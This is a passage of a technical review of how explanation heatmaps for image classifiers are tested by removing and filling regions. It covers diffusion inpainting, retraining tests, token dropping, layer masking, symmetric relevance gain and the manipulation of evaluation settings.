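
Afshar and colleagues also ranked seven heatmap methods by how well they matched the annotated tumour outlines. The diffusion test put five of the seven in the same position as this ranking did, and the best of the other fills matched it on three. But the overlap scores of five methods differed by less than 0.005, so their order means little. Overlap with a tumour also doesn't show that the classifier used those pixels.

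### Painting a different object

Photographs have no equivalent of healthy tissue, since removing a dog doesn't determine what should take its place. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) erase the 16 × 16 patches that a heatmap ranks highest and use Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, to fill them with the classifier's second choice. If the classifier ranks "Labrador" first and "tabby cat" second, the prompt is "tabby cat". The heatmap gets credit only if the prediction changes to that class.

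This excludes absurd changes, such as a dog that becomes a jigsaw puzzle. Credit is also reduced if the heatmap for the new prediction marks areas that were neither repainted nor already evidence for the second class. On ResNet-50, this test separated heatmaps from a random ranking slightly better than blurring did (0.49 against 0.43, on a scale normalised for each test) and much better than deletion did (0.26).

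Some of that advantage may come from the generator. Stable Diffusion has trouble painting scattered areas, and a random ranking produces scattered patches. A compact but irrelevant area, such as an empty sofa next to the dog, would be a harder comparison than random patches. If the generator paints a convincing cat on the sofa, the prediction may change even though the sofa held no evidence for "Labrador". Cohen and colleagues replace at most 50% of the picture because the generator often adds another object beyond that point. It could sometimes do so in smaller areas too.

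The 22 participants in a study mostly preferred the heatmaps that this test ranked first. This shows that the heatmaps looked convincing, but a convincing heatmap can still be unfaithful. The test also works only for classes that the generator can generate recognisably, which for ResNet-50 was 661 of ImageNet's 1,000.

### Seals, boats and fake images

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, show how hard it can be to control the new content. They used Stable Diffusion to edit 44 drone photographs in which a detector had found harbour seals. When Stable Diffusion replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found none in 36 of the photographs.

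When they asked for boats instead, only 20 of the 44 edits produced a plausible boat. The detector classified half of those boats as seals, and sometimes gave opposite results for two similar-looking boats. This shows that the detector confuses boats with seals, but a tester can't tell from such a picture how much the original seal contributed to the detector's result. These edits replaced whole animals and didn't compare heatmaps, but a pixel-flipping test with generated content has the same problem.

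For some classifiers, how the fill is generated can affect the result. A detector of AI-generated pictures relies on traces that diffusion models leave, and diffusion inpainting adds those traces. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) therefore rules out this kind of fill and notes that a tester can instead copy the region from a paired source image where one exists.

One check is to use the generator to replace the same amount of content, chosen at random instead of from the heatmap. If the score falls just as much, using the heatmap to choose the content made no difference. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) uses this control for a method that regenerates video.

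Generated fills are also slow to produce. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days for 50,000 images on one A100 graphics processor, or 8.6 seconds per image. At that speed, 100 replacement steps for each of the 5,040 pictures in Samek's 2015 protocol would take about 50 days, even without its ten repetitions.

### Retraining the classifier

Instead of making the fill look like the training images, a tester can make the training images contain the fill. Hooker and colleagues did this in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

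1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in all the pictures with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from a random start on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the heatmap method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of computing heatmaps at five levels of removal on three datasets, training five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in total. Few others had the computing resources to do this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR to compare eight methods, but only on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet would have required too much training.

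The main objection is that the heatmap explains the original network, not the new one. Hooker and colleagues reply that if the new network's accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. They test several levels of removal because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed.

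The reply is only partly convincing. Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass around them. A faithful heatmap marks the grass, and the tester removes it. The new network learns to recognise the cow itself, so accuracy stays high and the faithful heatmap scores poorly. A heatmap that wrongly marked the cow might do better. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels contain information missing from the rest of the picture, and the original network may or may not have used that information.

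### Smoother heatmaps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) make the same point in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with a two-pixel image whose label depends only on the first pixel. One heatmap marks whichever pixel the model relies on. A second always marks the first pixel and so contains no information about the model, yet it gets the better ROAR score.

In the 2026 version of their paper, they tested real heatmaps on three datasets. They smoothed each heatmap with a narrow Gaussian filter ($\sigma = 1$), without using the picture or the network. Smoothing can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, so ROAD's linear fill doesn't remove this bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported one such case on CIFAR-10,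 where smoothing a heatmap made its ROAR result similar to those of two naturally smooth methods.

The shape of the removed area explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph before retraining. The retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when they removed random single pixels and 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle. When single pixels are missing, their neighbours show nearly the same content, and a retrained network can use it. ROAD's fill reconstructs isolated pixels from those neighbours.

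The opposite happens without retraining, where scattered constant-coloured dots lower the score faster than a solid area. Retraining thus replaces a bias towards scattered heatmaps with a bias towards smooth ones. The improvement from smoothing may sometimes be deserved, because smoothing can average out noise and make the existing information easier to use, even though it adds none.

### Training with one patch missing

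Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid training a new network for each heatmap. They briefly train an existing network on pictures, replacing one randomly chosen patch with the mean colour in half of them. They leave the other half complete so that the network remains used to normal pictures. The position of the missing patch doesn't depend on the picture or its class, so the mask contains no information about the class.

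Their test, the in-domain single deletion score (IDSDS), divides each picture into $P$ patches, usually 16. For each patch $m$, the tester adds up the heatmap's values to get $A_m$, then removes only that patch and records the fall in the class's raw score, $d_m$. The result for $N$ pictures is

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\left((A_1,\dots,A_P),\,(d_1,\dots,d_P)\right),$$

where $r$ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists have the same order. With four patches, heatmap totals of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and falls of 2.0, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 give a correlation of 0.8, because the two middle patches are in the wrong order.

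This partly answers the objection to retraining, because the heatmap and the measured falls come from the same network, and testers can use that network for every heatmap method. It still differs from the network the tester started with, so Hesse and colleagues checked how much the extra training had changed it. For ResNet-50, the probability of the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Grad-CAM heatmaps changed by 0.047, compared with 0.193 between the two designs.

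The extra training raised accuracy on complete pictures slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. On pictures missing the patch whose removal did the most harm, it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0%, recovering about a third of the accuracy originally lost. These checks suggest that the network behaves much as before, but it could have learned to use different evidence for a few classes without the average showing it.

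The test is more limited than pixel flipping. Each of the 16 patches in a 224 × 224 picture is 56 pixels wide, so the score doesn't measure detail inside a patch. With 64 patches, most heatmap methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare. Removing one patch at a time also misses evidence that appears twice. If a picture contains two dogs in different patches, removing either may hardly change the network's output, although removing both would. The tester can't remove both, because the network was trained to handle only one missing patch.

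### Why a transformer can skip a patch

Some networks can leave out a region without a fill or any extra training. A standard vision transformer processes a picture in these steps:

1. Cut the picture into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. Turn each patch into a token and add a code for its position.
3. Add an extra token, the class token, to collect information for the prediction.
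4. In each layer, update every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens.
5. Compute the class scores from the class token.

The tester removes a patch by deleting its token after step 2. The other tokens keep their position codes, so the network still has the information that a patch of fur came from the top left.

The deletion works because the average in step 4 can have any number of terms. Token $i$ receives

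$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $v_j$ is the information from token $j$ and $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant it is to token $i$. The weights $a_{ij}$ always add up to 1. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the tester deletes the first, the others get 0.6 and 0.4.

A convolution lacks this flexibility. A 3 × 3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine fixed weights, one for each position. Leaving out a missing pixel is therefore the same as filling it with zero, which usually means black or the mean colour. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* describes the difference as one between a set of separate tokens and a continuous grid.

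That paper says that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias. The mask's colour has no effect, since the network receives no fill, but the position codes of the remaining tokens still reveal which ones are missing. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore go too far when they say that dropping tokens makes the network completely insensitive to the mask's shape as well as its colour. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the predictions stayed more varied and more closely related to the original class when they dropped tokens.

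The number of tokens is also unusual, since a network trained on 196 tokens per image has rarely, if ever, processed only 40. A patch of sky that received 2% of the class token's attention may receive 10% when most of the other patches are removed.

### Masking the attention

Instead of deleting a token, a tester can prevent the other tokens from using it. Setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for a removed token $j$ makes its weight zero, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. If the tester does this in every layer, the prediction is the same as if the token had been deleted. The number of tokens stays constant, so the program can process pictures with different missing patches together. Poolpol and colleagues used this method, called attention masking, in their test on breast scans.

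If the tester masks only the later layers, the other tokens have already absorbed some of the patch's content in the earlier ones. The result also depends on whether the program masks before or after it computes the weights. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) describes masking as zeroing columns of the attention matrix, where column $j$ holds the weights that all the tokens give to token $j$. In the example above, zeroing the first weight leaves 0.3 and 0.2. Unless the program rescales them, the token receives only half as much information as usual, which is another change that did not occur in training.

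That paper masks the most influential tokens first and measures the accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. For a standard vision transformer, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.79 when tokens were masked in random order and 0.33 when they were masked in order of the class token's attention, so masking alone doesn't explain the fall. However, the experiment ranked tokens inside the network and didn't test heatmaps of the picture.

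### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a similar technique for convolutional networks, which they call layer masking. A convolution needs a value at every position, so they fill the gap temporarily and do so again at each layer. The program passes a mask through the network together with the picture:

1. Set the missing values to zero.
2. Fill the missing cells next to the border with the average of their known neighbours. Repeat this inwards until the filled strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
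3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask. An output counts as known if at least one known value contributed to it.
5. Before the final classification, average only over the known positions.

The strip in step 2 prevents a sudden change from picture to zero, which would trigger the edge filters. Step 4 keeps the outputs along the border because otherwise the known area would shrink at every layer until nothing was left.

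Keeping positions whose inputs are only partly known shrinks the gap. In a plain stack of 3 × 3 layers, a gap 16 positions wide loses one position on each side per layer and closes after eight layers. The gap stays open longer in ResNet-50, which has shortcuts that carry earlier values past some layers. Where a shortcut rejoins the main path, a position counts as known only if it is known in both. The removed content never enters the network, but the temporary fill affects some of the values near the border.

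Layer masking greatly reduced the crossword effect in ResNet-50. With grey 16 × 16 squares, random removal had done more damage than removing the most relevant squares first. With layer masking, the area under the accuracy curve was, as expected, lowest for most relevant first (0.484), followed by random order (0.577) and least relevant first (0.703). With half of the squares missing at random, the network still classified more than 70% of the pictures correctly.

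The gap between the last two orders was slightly smaller than with grey squares (0.219 against 0.247). Grey squares would therefore seem the better method by this measure alone, despite the crossword effect.

Layer masking also reduced the influence of the mask's outline. Its average accuracy was lower than with black or grey fill when the mask covered the object exactly, but higher when Balasubramanian and Feizi cut the mask into quarters and rearranged them. Both results would be expected if the network gets little information from the object's silhouette and the fill interferes little with its predictions.

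### What stays unusual without a fill

Even without a fill, the network has to classify an incomplete picture, unlike the photographs it was trained on. A sofa may hide part of a dog in a training photograph, but the network can still process the sofa. A fall in the score can therefore come partly from this unfamiliarity, and how much probably depends on the network. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that DeiT, a type of vision transformer, handled missing regions better than ResNet-50, even when ResNet-50 used layer masking.

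A tester could train a transformer with randomly dropped tokens so that incomplete images resemble its training data. But this would produce a different network, and the tester would again have to show that explanations of the new network apply to the original.

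## How far do these choices change which explanation method wins?

The fill and the order of replacement can turn the best explanation method into the worst. Blücher and colleagues show this with three common heatmap methods: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients and saliency (plain gradients). They filled removed regions either with content from a random training picture or by diffusion inpainting, and replaced regions in both orders.

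| Place | Training picture, MoRF | Training picture, LeRF | Diffusion, MoRF | Diffusion, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

With either fill, integrated gradients ranks first with one order and last with the other. Someone who ran only one of the four tests could report a clear winner without noticing any problem.

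### Scoring the fill with the random-order curve

To compare fills without using any heatmap, Blücher and colleagues take the area under the random-order curve. They call it the reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. Written as a plain average, it is

$$\text{R-OMS} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{random}}\right)\right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over pictures and random orders. In the three-region example from the start, the random-order curve runs 0.90, 0.75, 0.55, 0.20, so R-OMS is 0.60. A high value means that the network still recognises the original class when many regions are missing.

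The score uses the probability of the original class rather than the highest probability of any class. A network can assign a very high probability to "crossword puzzle" when grey fills half of a dog image, and using the highest probability would then make the fill look reliable.

Blücher and colleagues measured how much R-OMS changed when they varied one choice at a time. The typical change was 0.188 for the fill, 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. These numbers depend on the options they compared. Their fills ranged from a constant colour to a diffusion model, so comparing only black with grey might produce a smaller change.

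The effect of a fill also depends on the number and size of the regions and on how the network was trained. Constant colours and content from training pictures disturbed the network less when the regions were few and large. Inpainting worked better with many small regions, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. A standard ResNet-50's confidence fell quickly when regions were filled with the dataset's mean colour, while a ResNet-50 with modern training still predicted the right class in heavily altered pictures.

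Filling regions with content from training pictures scored low even though every pixel came from a real photograph, probably because the content contradicted the rest of the picture. Diffusion inpainting scored highest. Its scores were close to those from dropping a vision transformer's tokens, and the two methods produced similar internal activations in the network.

However, a high R-OMS doesn't prove that a fill is good, because the score can't distinguish a fill that keeps the picture realistic from one that fails to remove the content. A fill that left every region unchanged would get the highest score. Blurring can also raise the score by leaving evidence in place, and a diffusion model can raise it by painting the missing object again.

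### Why the two orders disagree

Blücher and colleagues then ran the full test with 40 combinations of settings: five fills, four numbers of regions (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two ResNet-50s. They ranked six heatmap methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet pictures. The 40 combinations produced 17 different rankings in MoRF order and 23 in LeRF order. Where R-OMS was low, the random order beat established methods in both MoRF and LeRF order.

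Part of the explanation is how much room each test leaves for a heatmap to beat the random order. Let $M$, $R$ and $\Lambda$ be the areas under the MoRF, random-order and LeRF curves. The gains over random order are

$$G_{\text{MoRF}} = R - M, \qquad G_{\text{LeRF}} = \Lambda - R.$$

Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the gain can't exceed $R$ in MoRF order or $1 - R$ in LeRF order. If a harsh fill gives $R = 0.2$, even a perfect heatmap can gain at most 0.2 in MoRF order and 0.8 in LeRF order. If a gentle fill gives $R = 0.8$, these limits are reversed. When the limit is low, small disturbances can decide the ranking.

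The experiments fit this account. As R-OMS rose, the heatmap methods' curves moved further apart in MoRF order (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together in LeRF order (−0.92). This also explains the opening table. The curves have more room to separate in LeRF order with a harsh fill such as training-picture content, and in MoRF order with a gentle one such as diffusion. Both of those tests rank LRP first, saliency second and integrated gradients last.

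### The symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues propose adding the two gains, so that the random-order area cancels out:

$$\text{SRG} = G_{\text{MoRF}} + G_{\text{LeRF}} = \Lambda - M.$$

This symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is essentially the ABPC that Samek and colleagues had proposed in an appendix in 2015. In the three-region example, the gains are 0.0875 and 0.095, and their sum is the ABPC of 0.1825. (One equation in the 2024 preprint swaps the labels "higher better" and "lower better" for the two orders. Its first figure and later formulas use the directions given here, with a low MoRF area and a high LeRF area counting as good.)

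SRG reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. It also made the scores steadier. Across the 40 combinations, the standard deviation of LRP's score was about 0.02 for SRG, compared with 0.10 for the MoRF gain and 0.11 for the LeRF gain.

Blücher and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say in the published abstract that SRG resolves the disagreement. The random-order area drops out of the formula, but the distance between the MoRF and LeRF curves can still depend on the fill. In the three-region example, the harsher fill cut that distance from 0.1825 to 0.0175. They observed stable rankings for six methods, two versions of one network and five fills, none of which was blur. A consistent ranking can also be wrong if every setting favours the same kind of heatmap.

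With Telea's inpainting and 25 regions, the SRG scores on the standard ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Heatmap method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, made with the same inpainting | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, made with the mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

A region's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that region joins a set of visible regions, taken over many such sets. Computing it requires filling in the hidden regions, so a heatmap can use the same fill as the test. Here, matching the fills improved the Shapley result by 0.07, more than the 0.05 gap between the mismatched version and LRP. Shapley values won either way, but matching fills could easily decide a closer comparison. Shapley values also had the advantage of scoring whole regions directly, while the other methods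 in the table score pixels, and those scores had to be averaged over each region.

### Four ways to remove patches from breast scans

In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, by contrast, the fill mainly changed how much the methods outperformed random order. The researchers tested heatmaps on 116 scans labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The table gives the deletion scores (lower is better) for heatmaps that explain a specific class.

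| Order of removal | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Best method's lead over random | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.176 |

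Under black fill, the 95% intervals for Grad-CAM (0.338 to 0.356) and random order (0.348 to 0.363) overlap. Under attention masking, they are far apart (0.314 to 0.358 for Grad-CAM and 0.479 to 0.546 for random order).

Poolpol and colleagues rescaled the scans so that pixel values count standard deviations from the mean, then set black to −10 and white to +10, both outside the range of any test scan. When they used each scan's own darkest value instead of −10, the lead over random order was almost as large as with attention masking. Black therefore probably caused problems because no scan contains a value close to it, rather than because it is dark.

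The scores with black fill are also close to 1/3. A network that gives the same three probabilities for every scan has an average confidence of exactly 1/3 over the three true classes, because the probabilities add up to 1. The random-order score of 0.355 suggests that a few black patches were enough to make the network's output nearly the same for every scan, after which the order of the remaining patches hardly mattered.

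Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on how patches are removed, but their table supports this less than it seems to, because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the top two places in every column. Their order under black fill is the reverse of their order under the other two pixel fills, but their scores differ by no more than 0.010 and their intervals overlap. The lower places are less certain, since GMAR's score under attention masking is 0.412 in one of the paper's tables and about 0.445 in another.

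Other decisions had more effect on which method won. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the higher insertion score (0.637 against 0.621), but gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% of the deletion test. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's heatmaps over the three classes, to compare them fairly with methods that can't target a class, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. It fell from joint first to last among the methods, ahead of only random order.

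### A reversal that the data can't confirm

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* reports a bigger change, in heatmaps for a network that detects AI-generated photographs in online reviews. For each photograph, the score is the heatmap's AOPC minus a random map's AOPC, so a positive score means that the heatmap beat random order. The blur results come from 368 photographs that an AI tool had partly edited, and the mean-colour results from 120 of them.

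| Heatmap | Blur | Mean colour | 95% interval with mean colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one superpixel at a time | −0.76 | +2.36 | −0.15 to 6.56 |
| Smallest connected area that changes the output | −1.06 | +0.78 | −0.30 to 2.27 |
| Combination of superpixel maps | −0.84 | +1.80 | −0.46 to 5.42 |
| Blob in the centre of the picture | −0.76 | +1.41 | −0.25 to 3.85 |
| Edge filter | +0.20 | −0.66 | −2.89 to 0.74 |

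The edge filter ranks first with blur and last with the mean colour, while the superpixel maps score negative with blur and positive with the mean colour. But every interval with the mean colour includes zero, as do the blur intervals for the superpixel maps and the edge filter. The largest value, +2.36, comes from a handful of photographs. That heatmap's median advantage was −0.08, and it beat the random map on only 53 of the 120 photographs. The centre blob, which ignores the network, scored higher than one of the superpixel maps with either fill.

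In a related run, the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, so its output was nearly constant and left little to explain. With a better detector and blur as the fill, 12 of 17 heatmaps beat the random map on 200 edited photographs. The paper did not repeat the mean-colour test on that detector, so we don't know whether changing the fill would change how the heatmaps rank. The blur test may also favour occlusion, one of the top methods, because occlusion makes its heatmaps by blurring patches.

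### Choosing settings to favour a method

If several settings are acceptable, a tester can try them all and report the one that suits a favoured method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Let $F(e, a)$ be the score of heatmap $e$ under settings $a$, written so that higher is better, and let $A$ be the set of settings that a reviewer would accept. To favour method $m$ over its rivals, the tester looks for

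$$\max_{a \in A} \left[ F(e_m, a) - \sum_{j \neq m} F(e_j, a) \right].$$

They included only ordinary choices in $A$: three region sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise and a Gaussian blur), and whether to normalise the heatmap. These give 18 combinations, few enough to try one by one. They compared LRP, saliency and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs.

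On handwritten digits, changing only the fill changed which method won. With uniform noise, saliency scored best (20.23, against 25.19 for LRP, where lower is better). With blur, LRP scored best (19.31, against 22.96 for saliency). On a set of small chest X-rays, each of the three methods could be made to win.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
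| None (the default) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Saliency |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | Kernel SHAP |

Scores are comparable only within a row. Wickstrøm and colleagues seem to add up the scores over the steps without dividing by the number of steps, so halving the region size roughly doubles the total. This also inflates some of their other results. For example, choosing the settings that gave LRP its lowest score on the digits reduced that score from 25.20 to 7.86, but larger regions alone would have roughly halved it.

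Manipulating the settings did not always change which method won. On ImageNet, saliency scored best under the default settings and all three manipulated ones. Some of the reversals that did occur are narrow, such as 19.55 against 19.95, and the tables give no intervals for these scores.

### Ranking across all the settings

As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable setting and averaging the ranks. For $n$ methods, the mean resilience rank of method $m$ is

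$$\text{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{\text{rank}_m(a)}{n},$$

where the best method under a setting has rank 0 and the worst has rank $n-1$. With three methods, a method that always won would score 0 and one that always lost would score 0.67.

Averaged over four datasets, LRP had an average rank of 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, where lower is better. On ImageNet, saliency won under the default settings but had the worst average rank (0.41, against 0.26 for LRP). Its ranks had a standard deviation of 0.33, close to the maximum possible with three places, so it must have come first under some settings and last under many others. LRP had a better average rank because it was more consistent.

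The defence makes it harder to hide an unfavourable setting, but a tester can still influence the result by choosing what goes into the set $A$. Suppose method X wins with either kind of noise and method Y wins with blur. X has the better average rank when the set contains two kinds of noise and one blur, but Y does if the tester replaces one kind of noise with a second blur width. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. They also note that the ranks depend on which other methods are compared and that the amount of computation grows quickly.

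### Does averaging over fills remove the bias?

Some recent papers average the scores from different fills. *Learn to Rank* does this for black, mean-colour and blurred fills, and gives the separate results in a supplement. On a vision transformer, the average difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.473 for its own heatmaps and 0.496 for the best competing method. Three steps of further optimisation on each test picture raised its result to 0.527.

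Averaging works well against random error, because independent errors partly cancel. A bias cancels only if the fills err in opposite directions. For method $m$ and fill $j$, the measured score can be written as

$$s_{mj} = q_m + b_j + c_{mj},$$

where $q_m$ is the method's true quality, $b_j$ is the effect of the fill on every method, and $c_{mj}$ is the extra advantage or disadvantage that the fill gives to this method. The term $b_j$ disappears when we compare two methods. The average of $c_{mj}$ over the fills remains.

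Black and the mean colour both create hard edges, so they may both favour scattered heatmaps. Suppose a scattered heatmap is truly 0.02 worse than a smooth one, but hard edges give it an advantage of 0.08 with black and 0.07 with the mean colour. If blur has no bias, the measured difference between the scattered and smooth heatmaps is +0.06 with black, +0.05 with the mean colour and −0.02 with blur. These differences average +0.03, so the worse heatmap wins. Adding a white fill would probably make this result more likely, even though the test would cover more fills.

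Fills that produce large differences also count for more in an average. Møller and colleagues compared three heatmap methods under three fills on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scoring them by insertion minus deletion (higher is better).

| Fill | Ra-NEM (their own) | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

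Ra-NEM's lead over RISE is 0.199 with zeros but only 0.063 with blur, so zeros would contribute about three times as much as blur to its average lead. The methods still rank in the same order with all three fills, so changing the fill does not always reverse a ranking. The order is more likely to hold when the differences between methods are large. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM with these same three kinds of fill, so its lead might be smaller with a fill not used in training.

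### A high score through a different computation

A heatmap can also do well with several fills for a reason largely unrelated to the original prediction. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) made heatmaps by directly optimising the insertion score. For five levels of replacement, from 10% to 90% of the picture, they searched for the pixels that kept the class score highest. They required each smaller set of pixels to lie inside the next larger one, then averaged the five masks to produce the heatmap.

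They then tested whether these pixels restored the prediction through the same parts of the network that had produced it. On the intact picture, they looked at one of the network's last feature layers and switched off one channel at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. With the chosen channels switched off, they ran the insertion test again and computed

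$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score without those channels}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}.$$

A low $\rho$ means the score depends on the channels behind the original prediction. A high $\rho$ means the model assigned the partly restored picture to the same class through other channels, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

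| Heatmap | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.38 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 0.82 |
| Optimised, with internal activations kept close to the original | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.42 |

The optimised heatmap has by far the best insertion score and keeps 82% of it with the important channels switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed any method's score, so the test picks out channels that matter. In another check, the optimisation started from a black picture and produced the requested class 97.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the constrained version in the last row.

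The optimised heatmap has the worst deletion score in the table, which gives some warning. But it still ranks first on insertion minus deletion, and this difference is close to SRG because both tests used the same fill. More fills wouldn't necessarily help either. Zhang and McMillan optimised the heatmap against random solid colours and tested it with zeros, and its advantage over the constrained version persisted when they used blur for both.

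How much this counts against a heatmap is debatable. The marked pixels do restore the class score, and a model will process any partly filled picture somewhat differently from the original. Zhang and McMillan set no threshold above which $\rho$ becomes unacceptable. On a vision transformer, where they removed tokens instead of channels, the optimised heatmap's value (0.453) was slightly below those of two established methods (0.467 and 0.462), so the measure didn't distinguish it from them. The measure is most useful for heatmaps trained or tuned on the same test used to judge them, as in *Learn to Rank* and Ra-NEM.

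### A worked reporting protocol

Suppose a tester wants to compare heatmap methods A and B for one classifier on 500 photographs. The following protocol makes it harder for the tester to pick a setting that favors one method, and it helps readers see how much the result depends on the fill.

1. **Fix the settings in advance.** Before looking at any results, write down the pictures, regions, step size, stopping point and fills, the output to record, and what will count as a win. Decide how to score a failed heatmap as well. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* fixed a score of zero for empty heatmaps in its code before any run.
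2. **Run the random order with every fill.** Use several random orders per picture and show the curve. If it falls almost at once, the MoRF test has little room to separate the methods.
3. **Run both methods in both orders with every fill.** Report the MoRF and LeRF areas separately as well as the difference between them.
4. **Compare the methods picture by picture.** Subtract B's ABPC from A's for each picture and give an interval for the average difference.
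5. **Report each fill separately.** An average can follow, but it shouldn't replace the separate results.

With 49 regions, three fills and five random orders, this takes about 660,000 classifier runs, because each picture needs nine orders of 49 steps for each fill.

For step 4, let $\bar{d}$ be the average difference, $s$ its standard deviation across pictures and $N$ the number of pictures. An approximate 95% interval is

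$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

If $s$ is 0.15, the interval extends 0.013 to either side. Comparing the methods picture by picture matters because both tend to score high on some pictures and low on others. Separate intervals for A and B include that variation, so they can overlap even when one method is reliably better.

The formula assumes that the pictures are independent. The 368 edited photographs in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* showed 217 scenes, and treating each scene as one unit widened the intervals by 5% to 64%. The number of comparisons matters too. In one of the paper's experiments, 2 of 26 intervals excluded zero, which is about what chance would produce, according to the paper.

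Here are some invented results for the two methods.

| Fill | Random area | A: MoRF, LeRF | B: MoRF, LeRF | ABPC of A minus ABPC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.40 | 0.27, 0.56 | 0.30, 0.55 | +0.04 (0.027 to 0.053) |
| Blur | 0.62 | 0.50, 0.71 | 0.49, 0.73 | −0.03 (−0.043 to −0.017) |
| Inpainting | 0.58 | 0.41, 0.70 | 0.42, 0.70 | +0.01 (−0.003 to 0.023) |

Both methods beat the random order with every fill, in both removal orders. Method A is better with the mean colour, B is better with blur, and the difference with inpainting is too small to pick a winner. If the tester decided in advance that a winner must lead with all three fills, neither method wins. The average ABPC, 0.263 for A and 0.257 for B, suggests a small advantage for A and hides the reversal. The tester could then check whether A tends to mark large areas of colour, which blurring leaves mostly intact, or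 scattered pixels, where the hard edges of a constant fill raise the score.
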